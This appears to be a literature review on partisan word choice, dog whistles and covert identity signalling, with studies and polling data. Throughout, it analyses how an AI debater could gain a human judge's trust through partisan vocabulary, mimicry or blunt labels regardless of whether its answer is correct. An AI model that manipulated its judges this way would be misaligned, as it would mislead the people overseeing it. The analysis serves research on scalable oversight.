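Henderson and McCready (2024), in *Signaling without Saying*, use game theory to describe dog whistles. In their view, a coded phrase conveys the speaker's *persona*, the type of person the speaker appears to be, such as a devout evangelical. Listeners who hear the phrase update their beliefs about the speaker's persona, but they reach different conclusions because they know different things about who talks that way.

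Two listeners might both start with even odds that Bush is a committed opponent of abortion, then hear him mention Dred Scott. One follows the anti-abortion movement and believes that its supporters mention the case eight times as often as other politicians do. By Bayes' rule, her confidence rises from 50 to 89 percent (8/9). The other thinks that all politicians mention it equally often, so he stays at 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same sentence can be a strong signal to one person and no signal to another. Unlike the all-knowing observer in the congressional studies, each listener relies on their own estimate of who uses the phrase, which may be wrong.

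Dred Scott isn't exclusive to one side. *Response to Professor Blight’s Frederick Douglass and the Two Constitutions* notes that people on the left invoke the decision when they defend affirmative action. A listener who knew this would rely more on context, and might learn a lot about the speaker's politics from a mention of the decision in a discussion of judges but very little in a discussion of race.

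The persona account is closely related to Khoo's. *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* describes Henderson and McCready as adding social meaning to Khoo's theory of inferences. But the persona account puts more emphasis on who the speaker appears to be. Someone might recognise Bush as a fellow evangelical before working out anything about his views on Roe, and might trust him for that reason alone. *An account of overt intentional dogwhistling* (2022) similarly holds that the speaker expresses a perspective and sends a message about where they stand.

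Of the three accounts, this one most easily allows for a machine to signal identity even when everyone knows it is a machine. Speakers can present personas that aren't their own, as actors often do. A chatbot could therefore come across as a small-town conservative without anyone believing that it lives in a small town. But a judge could recognise the character and still not trust it, and no theory of meaning can settle whether the judge would.

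### Deniability

Bush could always have said he was talking about slavery. Saul draws here on the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's notion of *insinuation*, in which a speaker wants the audience to recognise a message but leaves it unstated and refuses to admit to it.

Khoo's theory explains why such denials are hard to disprove. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the point with the sentence "John went outside without an umbrella." A listener who believes that anyone who goes out in the rain without an umbrella gets wet will conclude that John got wet. But the speaker never stated that rule, so they can reject it and deny that John got wet without contradicting themselves.

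This makes it risky to accuse a speaker of having a hidden meaning. When Congressman Paul Ryan spoke about men not working "in our inner cities", Congresswoman Barbara Lee said he really meant black people. Ryan replied he was talking about poverty and family breakdown, and the argument turned to what he had in mind. Khoo thinks Lee should have said that most listeners would take the remark to be about black neighbourhoods, whether Ryan meant it that way or not.

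The same advice would suit an AI debater's opponent. The opponent can't prove that the other system meant to sound Republican, and the system may have had no such intention. But the opponent could tell the judge that Republicans use this phrase far more than Democrats do and that the writer is a machine with no party. This would use some of the opponent's limited space, but it would challenge what the judge infers about the speaker from the word.

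Listeners can use deniability too. Khoo points out that a person who supports a policy for a disreputable reason can give a respectable one, and may even believe it. Likewise, a judge who prefers the debater that sounds like an ally can sincerely say that its argument was better. Researchers therefore can't rely on judges' explanations of their votes, and have to vary the wording and see whether the verdicts change.

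### When covert signals pay

A speaker who can signal identity still has to decide how openly to do it. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) models this choice mathematically in a population where people cooperate best with those who share their norms and values, but often have to get along with people who don't.

Everyone in the model sends signals about themselves. An overt signal reaches a large fraction of the population and shows each receiver whether the sender is similar to them. A covert signal reaches a smaller fraction, all of whom are similar to the sender. Receivers then like, dislike or feel neutral toward the sender.

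Whether overt or covert signals work better depends on how people find partners. If they can choose freely, overt signals are often better because they make it easier to find similar people and avoid the rest. If they have to work with whoever is there, like two students assigned to the same project, being disliked is harmful, so covert signals, which make fewer enemies, are better.

Whether covert signals have an advantage also depends on how people treat strangers who haven't sent a signal they recognise. Smaldino and colleagues call receivers *generous* if they stay neutral and *churlish* if they dislike anyone who hasn't shown they are similar. Covert signals have no advantage in a population of churlish receivers, because people who miss the signal dislike the sender anyway.

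An AI debate has features of both situations, because the debaters can't choose their judge but the judge picks one of them. With a generous judge, neutral wording is safe. A churlish judge distrusts any speaker who doesn't sound like an ally, so a neutral debater would lose trust, and signaling openly would work better than hinting.

### A test with tweets

The original model assumes that outsiders never notice a covert signal. *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (van der Does, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory with real messages in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election and found this assumption too simple.

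They first had to find covert signals, which is difficult because outsiders, including researchers, tend to miss them. They collected tweets from politically engaged followers of far-left and far-right news accounts and recruited 1,992 Americans to rate 5,215 of the tweets. The raters came from the far left, the moderate left, the moderate right and the far right. They guessed the politics of each tweet's author, or marked the tweet as not political, and reported how negative and offensive they found it.

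A tweet could be classed as covert if strong partisans on its own side recognised it as political while moderates saw no clear leaning and took no offence. With overt tweets, all groups recognised the politics and the two sides reacted very differently. The researchers picked 20 covert and 20 overt tweets for each side from a shortlist of 164, and later reclassified two of the right-wing covert tweets as neither covert nor overt.

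This procedure selects tweets that casual readers miss, which are not necessarily the ones the other party misses. Van der Does and colleagues assumed that strong partisans watch the other side closely and are hard to fool. A committed Democrat might therefore spot a signal that a moderate Republican would miss.

In the main experiment, 481 participants first said whether they liked or disliked each of the 80 tweets. They then chose which of the 40 tweets from their own side to share with an audience of ten other participants. They earned one cent for each audience member who liked most of the tweets they shared, and lost either half a cent or one cent for each who disliked most of them. The eight rounds paired each of the two penalties with audiences containing one, four, six or nine out-group members. For some participants the out-group was the other party, and for the rest it was the more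 moderate or more radical wing of their own party.

Covert tweets only partly protected senders from the other party's dislikes. About 80 percent of the other party disliked overt tweets, and about 50 percent disliked covert ones. Likes from the sender's own party also fell, from about 80 percent for overt tweets to about 60 percent for covert ones. The experiment can't show whether the people who disliked a covert tweet had decoded it or would have disliked anything that didn't sound like their own side.

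Participants adapted to their audience. When the number of listeners from the other party rose from one to nine, they shared an estimated 0.73 more covert tweets per round, after adjusting for the total number they shared. But that total fell by more than five tweets, so they responded to a hostile audience mainly by sharing less. They showed no sign of shifting towards covert tweets when the whole audience came from their own party. The higher cost of dislikes also had no significant effect, perhaps because it changed a participant's pay by at most 20 cents.

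The results show that people choose different political messages for different audiences, and those who followed the theory earned more. The results are weaker evidence about vocabulary, because participants picked whole tweets from a list, and the covert and overt tweets differed in content as well as wording.

### The payoffs

Van der Does and colleagues also wrote a simpler model to match their experiment. There are *n* people in the audience, and a proportion *d* of them belong to the out-group. Each like is worth *b*, each dislike costs *c*, and *w*₀ is the speaker's basic pay. *R* is the probability that a listener recognises an overt signal. In-group members recognise a covert signal with probability *rI*, and out-group members with the lower probability *rO*. The expected payoffs are:

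overt = *w*₀ + *R* × [(1 − *d*)*nb* − *dnc*]

covert = *w*₀ + *rI* × (1 − *d*)*nb* − *rO* × *dnc*

From the likes and dislikes in the experiment, they estimated that *R* = 0.8, *rI* = 0.6 and *rO* = 0.5, and they set *b* = 1. Switching from an overt signal to a covert one then loses 0.2 of a like for each in-group listener (0.8 − 0.6) and avoids 0.3 of a dislike for each out-group listener (0.8 − 0.5). The two strategies are equally good when

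0.2 × (1 − *d*) = 0.3 × *dc*

If a dislike harms the signaler as much as a like helps (*c* = 1), then *d* = 0.4, so covert signals do better than overt ones once the out-group exceeds 40 percent of the audience. If a dislike does half as much harm (*c* = 0.5), the threshold is about 57 percent. These thresholds are calculated from the published equations; the paper does not report them.

The equations leave out the option of sending no signal by using neutral wording, which participants often seemed to prefer. This option earns only the basic pay if listeners treat neutral wording neutrally. The table includes it in the calculation for an audience of ten, with *c* = 1 and the basic pay left out.

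| Out-group members | Overt signal | Covert signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 9 | −6.4 | −3.9 | 0 |

Covert signals are the best of the three options only when the out-group makes up between 40 and about 55 percent of the audience. Above that range, they still beat overt signals, but silence is better than either. With the lower penalty, the range is about 57 to 71 percent. The ranges are narrow because *rO* is high. If out-group members never noticed covert signals, as the original theory assumed, a covert signal would always be at least as good as silence.

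### One judge or a panel

Participants could share only tweets from their own side, but a debater belongs to neither party and can use either one's vocabulary. If it knows that its only judge is a Republican, it can use Republican phrases with no out-group in the audience. An overt signal is then worth 0.8 and a covert one 0.6, so under the model, the debater does better with a phrase like "death tax" that every Republican will recognise than with a subtle hint that some will miss.

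However, the model doesn't include an opponent. An obvious phrase is easier for the other debater to point out, and the judge may resent the attempt. A hint is the better choice if the obvious phrase's extra risk of exposure loses the debater more, on average, than the 0.2 lost by hinting.

If the debater is unsure of the judge's party, *d* can stand for the probability that it guesses wrong. The debater would guess the more likely party, so *d* would never be above one half. A covert signal is better with *c* = 1 only if the debater is less than 60 percent sure of its guess, and a covert signal is never better with *c* = 0.5.

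The same reasoning applies to a mixed panel if each judge's vote counts separately. With three Republicans and two Democrats, 40 percent of the panel is in the out-group of a Republican-sounding debater, and overt and covert signals do equally well at *c* = 1. Under majority rule, three votes are enough to win, so the debater loses nothing by offending both Democrats, which favours the overt signal. A training reward based on the share of votes, like the one Kenton and colleagues used, gives the debater more reason to avoid offending them.

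These numbers are only a rough guide, because liking a tweet is different from deciding who won a debate, and most of the tweets were about the opposing party. A single phrase in a long argument would probably affect the judge much less.

### Why believe cheap words?

Anyone can say "death tax", so perhaps listeners should ignore it as a signal of identity. Biologists and economists have long argued that signals stay honest when the sender and receiver want the same thing, or when the signal is too difficult or damaging to fake. Tigers, for example, show their size by scratching trees higher than a small tiger can reach. No similar limit stops a debater from using whatever words help it win, and its interests conflict with the judge's whenever its assigned answer is wrong.

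Partisan words can still indicate a speaker's politics as long as few people fake them. Most people who say "death tax" aren't trying to deceive anyone about their politics and may have picked up the phrase from others on their side. But mimics can exploit a signal that is usually honest. The harmless scarlet kingsnake has stripes like those of the venomous coral snake, and predators avoid both as long as coral snakes are common enough. An AI debater could similarly pass as a partisan by using a party's vocabulary while most people who use it are real partisans. If machines did this often, judges would have good reason to stop treating the vocabulary as a sign of partisanship.

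Some covert signals are harder to fake because they require inside knowledge. Smaldino and colleagues compare an in-joke to a digital signature, since only a person with the right background can produce it. This requirement may keep out human impostors, but a language model trained on both parties' writing might be able to produce both parties' jokes.

Another way to be believed is to say something that makes enemies. Sosuke Okada and Nicholas Buttrick tested this idea in three preregistered experiments with 1,742 American conservatives, reported in *Love Him for the Enemies He Has Made* (2025). They wanted to understand why Mehmet Oz, a television doctor who ran for the Senate in Pennsylvania in 2022, posted provocative messages that seemed likely to put off moderates. They suspected that a candidate who offends Democrats shows Republican voters that he won't be able to make deals with the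 other side later.

Dolan (2025), in *Mehmet Oz's provocative rhetoric served as a costly signal, new study suggests*, describes experiments in which participants read posts by fictional Republican candidates. Some posts had inflammatory pro-gun messages and others had civil ones, such as "thoughts and prayers" after a mass shooting. In the first experiment, the candidates had either a typical Republican background or a more liberal one. Participants thought the inflammatory candidates were less willing to compromise, and the style of the post influenced them more than the candidate's background did. This is some evidence that rhetoric can outweigh what people know about the speaker.

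In the second experiment, the signal appealed to only some conservatives. Those who strongly disliked Democratic politicians trusted the inflammatory candidates more and were more willing to vote for them, while those with neutral or positive feelings about Democrats preferred the civil candidates.

But an inflammatory defence of guns and an offer of prayers differ in content as well as tone. The third experiment is more relevant to word choice because both candidates firmly opposed gun control and only the language differed. Participants again thought the inflammatory candidate was less willing to compromise, so the harsh wording did send the signal, but this time they trusted that candidate less on average and were less likely to vote for them. All participants were conservatives recruited online, and the experiments covered only one issue, so results might differ for other audiences and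 topics.

Even where offending people does build trust, the reasoning applies poorly to a machine. A senator who insults Democrats makes it harder to win their votes when he needs them. An AI debater has no career or allies to lose, so if its only judge were a Republican, it could insult Democrats without consequence. A judge who thought about this would not take the insult as proof of loyalty.

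## Experiments on readers: what they infer about a speaker, and whom they trust

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people notice the partisan leanings that researchers find in the *Congressional Record*. Some experiments ask people to guess a speaker's party from the speaker's words, and others measure which speakers people trust.

### Guessing a party from one word

Sloman, Oppenheimer and DeDeo (*Can we detect conditioned variation in political speech?*, 2021) used speech by members of the House of Representatives between 2012 and 2017. After removing common prepositions, members' names and other uninformative words, they had about 13.5 million words, 16,218 of them distinct. They gave each distinct word a log odds score, after adding one imaginary use by each party to keep every score finite.

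Few people listen to House speeches, so Sloman and colleagues compared these scores with scores from the 2012 and 2016 presidential debates, including the primaries. The two sets were only loosely correlated (0.33). Of the 2,408 words that appeared in both sources, 59 percent leaned towards the same party in both, compared with about half expected by chance. Many words therefore have no consistent leaning for a reader to learn, although the most partisan words were more likely to lean the same way in both sources.

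In the first study, 147 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated 78 single words by the likely party of the speaker. Half were words that Democrats used often and more than Republicans did, and the other half were the Republican equivalents. The scale ran from 1 (almost certain that the speaker is a Democrat) to 6 (almost certain that the speaker is a Republican), so a rating above 3.5 was a guess of "Republican".

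Participants gave Republican words an average rating of 3.81 and Democratic words 3.30. Their ratings were on the correct side of the midpoint 58.6 percent of the time, or for about 44 of the 75 words in the final analysis. Their ability to tell Republican words from Democratic ones was weak, but most of them had it, and 127 of the 147 did better than chance.

These guesses may have been based on the topic rather than on which party uses which word. Someone who hears a politician talk about money might guess whichever party they associate with money, regardless of the word the politician used. Sloman and colleagues illustrate the problem with "financial" and "monetary". The two words mean nearly the same thing, but House Democrats used "financial" more and House Republicans used "monetary" more. Knowing which party cares about money doesn't help a listener choose between them, so to guess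 correctly, the listener must have picked up which party prefers which word.

### Holding the meaning constant

In the second study, Sloman and colleagues tried to match words by meaning with word2vec, a program that rates two words as similar if they appear in similar contexts. They took the 88 closest pairs that had one strongly Democratic and one strongly Republican word. They asked some of the 96 participants which word in each pair suggested a Republican speaker, and asked the others which suggested a Democrat. Participants were right 52.0 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from guessing in the main statistical test.

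Word2vec identified synonyms poorly because opposites also appear in similar contexts, so the pairs included "evening" and "morning", and "good" and "bad". Participants did best on "illegal" and "undocumented". They were systematically wrong about "support" and "oppose", because Republicans said "support" more. Republicans controlled the House in those years, so Democrats probably had more bills to oppose, which is hard to guess from a general image of the parties.

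For the third study, the researchers matched synonyms by hand. They kept only words that leaned towards the same party in both the House and the presidential debates, and asked people whether the words in each pair could replace each other naturally. This left 25 pairs, such as "discussion" (Democratic) and "conversation" (Republican), or "kinds" (Democratic) and "types" (Republican). In Study 3a, 174 participants rated one word from each pair on the original six-point scale. In Study 3b, another 170 rated lists of five words that leaned towards the same party, as if they had overheard one person say them.

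| Study | What participants judged | Participants | Accuracy | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single words, meaning not controlled | 147 | 58.6% | 0.41 |
| 2 | Pairs of words that appear in similar contexts | 96 | 52.0% | 0.09 |
| 3a | Single words from pairs of synonyms | 174 | 53% | 0.16 |
| 3b | Lists of five words from those pairs | 170 | 57.2% | 0.30 |

The standardised effect is the gap between responses to Republican and Democratic words, divided by the variation the statistical model leaves unexplained. It fell by more than half between Study 1 and Study 3a, which suggests that much of the success in Study 1 came from what the words meant. The remaining effect was fragile. Participants rated the Republican synonym as significantly more Republican in eight of the 25 pairs, but rated the Democratic synonym as significantly more Republican in three.

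Lists of five words were easier, so people can combine weak clues to some extent. But participants recognised 64.7 percent of the Republican lists and only 49.8 percent of the Democratic ones. Part of that difference may come from a general tendency to answer "Republican", which would raise the Republican score and lower the Democratic one. Comparing the average ratings avoids this problem. Republican lists averaged 3.96 and Democratic lists 3.54, so participants did tell the two apart.

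Even these modest scores overstate how well a reader could identify a real speaker's party. An answer counted as correct if it matched the party that used the word more, but the other party used the word too. The average word in Study 3 was only about 1.3 times as common in one party as in the other, so an observer who knew the exact rates would name the speaker's party correctly about 57 percent of the time. A reader who recognises the word's leaning 53 percent of the time would name the party correctly about 50.4 percent of the time.

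A rough calculation from the averages that Sloman and colleagues report suggests that, with five independent words that all lean the same way, the perfect observer would be right about 80 percent of the time and the readers in Study 3b about 54 percent. An AI debater would therefore probably gain very little from swapping "kinds" for "types", even throughout a speech. A computer can infer a speaker's party from a long series of weak signals, but human readers miss most of that information.

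### Words with a political reputation

Results varied widely between words, which the averages do not show. Participants in Study 3a got the pair "barriers" and "walls" right, for example. Either word could describe what Donald Trump wanted to build on the Mexican border, so their meanings don't indicate which party prefers which word. Sloman and colleagues suggest that his slogan "build the wall" made the Republican word memorable. "Types" has never been in a famous slogan, and few people have reason to associate it with a party.

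The *Appendix to "What Would You Say?"* (Schulz 2024) explains how Schulz chose phrases for a series of surveys. A program first found the terms that best separated liberal from conservative Twitter users in a million tweets. Many of these terms had no symbolic value. Some were common on one side just because politically active people talk more about their opponents than about their allies, and others were ordinary religious words. "President Trump" was a more interesting right-wing term because the title shows respect.

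Schulz therefore picked the final phrases partly by hand, with suggestions from colleagues and survey participants, and included both "estate tax" and "death tax". Survey respondents then said whether they would use each phrase themselves. Their answers don't directly show what people infer when someone else uses a phrase, but the selection process helps explain why participants in the guessing studies did so poorly with most words.

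A debater that wants a human judge to notice its vocabulary must therefore rely mostly on words known to be political, like "illegal" and "undocumented", which are also the easiest for an opponent to point out.

### How people describe friends and opponents

Besides vocabulary, how abstractly speakers describe behaviour is a clue to their side. People tend to describe their own group's good behaviour abstractly, as a trait, and its bad behaviour concretely, as a single event. They do the reverse for outsiders. "Sam is violent" sounds like a judgement of Sam's character, whereas "Sam hit her friend" describes a single event.

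Shanette Porter, Michelle Rheinschmidt-Same and Jennifer Richeson tested whether listeners notice this habit, in research summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Infer a Speaker's Social Identity from Subtle Linguistic Cues*. Participants imagined someone telling them about a man named Peter. The researchers implied to half of them that Peter was a Democrat and to the rest that he was a Republican.

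Participants read about Peter, who helped a person in a wheelchair but was also rude. In one version, an unknown speaker described his helpfulness as a trait ("Peter is helpful") and his rudeness only as an action. In the other, the speaker did the reverse, saying that Peter pushed the wheelchair up the ramp and describing his rudeness as a trait. Readers of the first version were more likely to think that Peter and the speaker belonged to the same group. The result held whether Peter was a Democrat or a Republican, and a second study found the same pattern for Christians. Participants also drew the inference when nobody had asked them to think about the speaker's group.

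A debater could use this kind of signal whenever it describes a politician whose party the judge knows. For example, it could call a senator generous instead of saying that the senator voted to help family farms. No list of partisan phrases would include "generous", because the clue is which politician the word describes.

Participants' own affiliations did not affect which group they thought the speaker belonged to, but there was a trend for those affiliations to affect how much they liked the speaker. Recognising a speaker's side is a separate step from favouring the speaker, and Porter and her colleagues have good evidence of recognition but only a hint of favouritism.

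### Adding and removing a slogan

A political hashtag is a much more obvious signal. #BlackLivesMatter is the slogan of a movement against the mistreatment of black Americans, particularly by the police, and #AllLivesMatter arose in response to it. For *Hashtags as signals of political identity*, Powell, Kim and Smaldino (2023) collected 3.5 million tweets from 2020 that contained one or the other. They selected 260 in which the hashtag came at the end, so they could remove it without breaking the sentence. They also chose 40 neutral tweets on topics like weather, food and traffic, to which they could add a hashtag.

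Each of the 1,244 participants saw 30 tweets, either all with hashtags or all without, and marked each one as racist, offensive, both or neither. Participants on the left objected more to the #AllLivesMatter tweets and those on the right objected more to the #BlackLivesMatter tweets. Political views predicted these ratings better than age, gender, race or religiosity did.

Removing the hashtags greatly reduced this political divide, though some of it remained. The effect varied by tweet. Some messages were clear enough without the hashtag, but for the four most affected tweets, the hashtag changed the share of people who objected by 41 to 62 percentage points.

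The neutral tweets are the most useful part of the experiment because they contained nothing political to agree or disagree with. Adding #AllLivesMatter made liberals much more likely to rate a tweet on a topic such as the weather as racist or offensive. Conservatives reacted only weakly to #BlackLivesMatter, and the increase in their "racist" ratings could easily have been due to chance. The sample leaned strongly left, which made an effect among conservatives harder to detect.

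Liberals also objected somewhat more to neutral tweets when they included #BlackLivesMatter. Powell and colleagues suspect that a serious slogan seemed out of place on a trivial message. If so, a debater that inserts a partisan phrase into an unrelated argument risks annoying the people the phrase is supposed to please.

Liberals may have disliked the #AllLivesMatter tweets because they found the hashtag's statement offensive, rather than because they disliked whoever had written them. Participants judged only the tweets, and nobody asked them to guess an author's party or say whether they would trust that person.

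Participants also predicted that people they knew would share their ratings, but did not expect the same of people outside their social circle. They seem to have understood that their reaction to a slogan was typical of their own group.

### Trusting speakers who use the right words

Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Partisan language in a polarized world*, measured trust directly in two experiments with 1,121 Democrats and Republicans. They described each of several political events in three ways. For example, a change to voting rules could "expand voting rights" (liberal), "reduce election security" (conservative) or "expand mail-in voting" (neutral).

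The first experiment presented these descriptions as public statements by fictional people, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Each statement appeared next to a detailed report of what had happened, which the researchers told participants to treat as accurate. Participants rated how trustworthy, moral and open-minded the speaker seemed and how much criticism the speaker deserved. They also said whether they would like to discuss politics with the speaker, and guessed the speaker's party.

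Participants rated speakers who used wording from the participants' own side as more trustworthy than neutral speakers, and those who used the other side's wording as "far less trustworthy" than neutral ones, in the words of Walker and colleagues. The other ratings followed the same pattern. Participants also considered speakers who used the other side's wording less moral and more closed-minded, and were less interested in talking to them.

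In Smaldino's signalling model, these readers would be closer to generous than to churlish. They trusted a neutral speaker less than an apparent ally, but didn't treat neutral wording as a sign of an enemy. This makes neutral wording a fairly safe choice for a debater, and Walker told PsyPost that it was the best way to earn trust from both parties at once.

A debater that is unsure of the judge's party has to weigh a likely gain in trust against a possible loss, a tradeoff like the one in the tweet experiment. If a wrong guess loses three times as much trust as a right guess gains (a ratio invented for illustration), partisan wording is worth using only when the debater is more than 75 percent sure of the judge's party.

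### Opinions about the event

The second experiment tested how the wording affected participants' own opinions. They read about the same events and said how much they agreed with the actions involved. Some received only a short description in partisan or neutral wording, while others also received more details. Wording from participants' own side made their opinions more extreme. The details reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

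This is weaker evidence for an identity effect than it may appear. "Expand voting rights" makes a policy sound good, and "reduce election security" makes it sound bad. If Democrats read the first phrase and Republicans read the second, ordinary framing would push the two groups further apart even if neither considered the speaker.

Such framing also works without reference to political parties. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) found in *Controlling the narrative* that 1,906 US participants judged an action more favourably when its description used a pleasant term, such as "enhanced interrogation", instead of "torture".

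The effect of the extra details is encouraging for debate, because a debate is supposed to give the judge facts. A judge who has read how many farms owe the estate tax should be less swayed by the tax's name than one who has only heard the name. But participants in the first experiment had a full factual account, and they still put more trust in speakers who used the wording of the participants' own side. Since everyone had the account, the experiment can't show whether it weakened that preference.

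The partisan experiments first appeared in Walker's (2023) dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*. Participants also thought that both the pleasant and the unpleasant descriptions of an action were largely truthful, and they trusted the people who used them considerably more than they trusted liars. A debate judge would therefore probably not accept an opponent's charge that a slanted term is a lie.

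### Sounding sincere

Some contested terms differ in how considerate they sound as well as in which party prefers them. *Tell It Like It Is* (Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino, 2019) defines political correctness as using language or behaviour to seem sensitive to others' feelings, especially those of disadvantaged groups. By this definition, "undocumented immigrants" is more politically correct than "illegals".

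In a pilot study and nine experiments with 4,956 people in all, speakers who used the less politically correct labels seemed less warm but more authentic. The research focused mainly on one part of authenticity, whether a person seems to resist outside influence. Someone who says "illegals" appears to say what they think regardless of what others expect, and a further experiment suggested that this is because such a speaker seems less strategic.

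Conservatives especially saw the blunt speakers as authentic, and liberals especially saw them as cold. The pattern reversed when the labels described a group that conservatives sympathised with, such as poor white people, whom the less politically correct speaker called "white trash". Readers' feelings about the people under discussion can apparently produce this split, whatever they think about the speaker's party, so it need not mean that each side was rewarding people who talked like its own members.

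In their last main experiment, Rosenblum and colleagues had pairs of people debate politics live. They told one person in each pair to use either politically correct or politically incorrect language, and gave the partner no such instruction. Partners thought the politically correct debaters were easier to persuade. But both groups of debaters reported being persuaded to a similar degree, so their choice of words had given a false impression of how firmly they held their views.

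An AI debater could create the same false impression, because a judge might take a blunt label as a sign of real conviction. But the partners in this experiment judged how firm the other person was, and people don't always trust a firm speaker, as Okada and Buttrick found with harsh opponents of gun control.

### Shared identity or agreement?

In the first experiment by Walker and colleagues, the more strongly participants believed a speaker belonged to their own party, the better they rated that speaker. This fits the idea that partisan wording works by signalling identity, but also other explanations.

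A Republican who reads that a new law will "reduce election security" might trust the speaker for different reasons. She may decide that he is a Republican and trust him because of that. Or she may think the law is bad, trust him because he evidently agrees, and guess his party from his opinion. She might also believe that "reduce election security" is the more accurate description.

All three explanations predict that perceived party and trust will be correlated. The researchers controlled the wording each participant saw but not the party they perceived, so this correlation can't show what caused the trust.

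If readers trust speakers for agreeing with them, a debater defending an answer the judge dislikes can't gain much by using the judge's vocabulary, because the judge will still disagree with the answer. But if readers trust speakers for seeming to share their identity, the debater could use that vocabulary to win trust for any answer, including a wrong one.

How people present themselves suggests that identity matters apart from agreement. The preprint *Partisan sortedness is used to signal trustworthiness* proposes that Americans try to appear trustworthy by describing their non-political tastes as more typical of their party than they really are. A taste in music involves no policy to agree with, so any trust gained this way must come from group membership. But people could be mistaken about what makes others trust them.

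A survey with explicit party labels gives some evidence on the other side. In *A political spectrograph*, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025) showed political opinions to 508 people recruited to match the US population in age, gender, race and party. Each person rated 30 statements from a pool of 30 liberal, 30 conservative and 8 centrist ones, using one slider for how liberal or conservative the statement was and another for how much they agreed with it. For a randomly chosen group, each statement began with a label identifying the speaker, such as "A Democrat says".

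The labels had little effect on how ideological a statement seemed. They also did not noticeably increase participants' agreement with statements from their own party or reduce it for statements from the other one. Even without labels, liberals agreed with liberal statements and conservatives with conservative ones. Participants on the left and right gave each group of statements nearly the same average position on the scale, but ratings of a given statement varied a lot, with a typical standard deviation of about 20 points on the 100-point scale.

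If party membership had a strong influence of its own, these labels should have had more effect. But liberal statements always came from "a Democrat" and conservative ones from "a Republican", so readers learned little from the label that they couldn't have guessed from the opinion. A party label may also be easy to ignore when the speaker is otherwise anonymous. Sabin-Miller and colleagues measured agreement with the statement and feelings about it, not whether participants trusted the person who made it.

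The result may carry over to many AI debates. When one debater argues for repealing the estate tax and the other for keeping it, each answer already suggests a party, so vocabulary adds little. It could add more when both answers fit the same party. If one debater argued for immediate repeal and the other for a gradual phase-out, and only one said "death tax", that one might sound more like an ally to a Republican judge.

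None of these experiments separated the effect of a speaker's political identity from the effect of agreeing with the speaker. They could have done so by, for example, attributing a conservative opinion to a Democrat or having a speaker say "death tax" while defending the tax. The guessing studies by Sloman and colleagues removed differences in meaning but did not measure trust, and the trust experiments used phrases that also express an opinion.

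Another way to separate them is to tell readers who the speaker is before they see the wording. Walker and colleagues gave participants no information about their fictional speakers, and Walker told PsyPost that nobody yet knows whether a speaker's known politics would limit the effect of partisan wording. For an AI debate, the experimenter could tell readers that a machine had written every statement and that a coin toss had decided which side it argued for. If Republicans still trusted the machine more when it wrote "reduce election security", it could hardly be because they believed the writer was a Republican.

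## Surveys, campaigns and news copy: whether wording changes opinions

Pollsters and newspapers also change political words, usually with no partisan speaker in view, which helps show the effect of wording alone. The best-known example, calling the estate tax a "death tax", is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Frank Luntz's polling found a 10-point swing towards repeal when the question said "death tax", according to Business Insider, and people still cite the phrase as proof that a new name can turn the public against a policy.

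### Two tests of "death tax"

In April 2017 the polling company Ipsos ran a survey for National Public Radio (NPR) and split its online sample of about 1,010 American adults in half. It asked 507 of them whether they agreed that the "estate tax" should be abolished, and asked the other 503 about the "death tax". The two halves had nearly the same mix of Democrats and Republicans. Ipsos' *United States Tax Policy* (2017) gives these results:

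| Group | Would abolish the "estate tax" | Would abolish the "death tax" | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 65% | 76% | 11 |
| Democrats | 51% | 71% | 20 |
| Independents | 71% | 76% | 5 |
| Republicans | 81% | 83% | 2 |

The American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, had tested the same two names in 2002 and found a much smaller difference. Support for repeal was 72 percent with "estate tax" and 75 percent with "death tax", according to Good Authority's *Public Relations and the "Death Tax"* (2008). The blog post *Framing Is Massively Overrated* quotes an analysis that calls this difference statistically insignificant and adds that other pollsters' wording experiments had similar results.

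Chance could explain much of the disagreement between the 2002 and 2017 surveys and, by a rough calculation, just barely all of it. Ipsos gave a margin of error of 5 points for each half of its 2017 sample, so the difference between the halves has a margin of about 7 points, and the true effect could have been anywhere from about 4 to 18 points. The 2002 question had 1,346 respondents (Bartels 2006, *A Tale of Two Tax Cuts*), so its 3-point difference has a margin of roughly 5 points, and the true effect could have been as high as 8 points.

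Bartels reports that in a 2003 survey by NPR, the Kaiser Foundation and Harvard's Kennedy School, 54 percent favoured repealing the "federal estate tax", and 60 percent favoured repeal when the question mentioned the phrase "death tax". Opposition to repeal hardly changed, at 16 and 15 percent. The share who said they didn't know enough to answer was 29 and 26 percent, so the name may have mattered more to people without an opinion than to people who supported the tax.

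### Differences between the questions

The 2002 and 2017 surveys also gave people different information. In 2002, interviewers mentioned talk of "doing away with the tax on large inheritances" before giving one of the two names, so everyone heard what the tax was. In 2017, Ipsos gave only the name, and someone who had never followed the issue could easily have taken the "death tax" for a charge on every family that loses a relative. Changing the name may therefore have changed the content of the 2017 question, which the 2002 wording kept roughly constant.

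Earlier in the 2017 questionnaire, Ipsos had asked everyone whether the "estate tax" affects less than 1 percent of people who inherit, and half correctly said that it does. Some of those who later saw the words "death tax" may also have been confused because they didn't realise it was the same tax.

Ipsos also asked people to agree or disagree, without a "don't know" option. In the same month, Rasmussen Reports' *Voters Ready to Check Off 'Death Tax,' Many Deductions* (2017) found that 46 percent of likely voters wanted to eliminate the "death tax", 32 percent did not and 22 percent were undecided. Ipsos had found 30 points more support for abolishing the tax under the same name. Leaving out the undecided voters raises Rasmussen's figure to 59 percent, still 17 points below Ipsos's. The two companies sampled different groups, so question format may not explain the whole gap, but the gap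 is larger than the effect of the name in any of these surveys.

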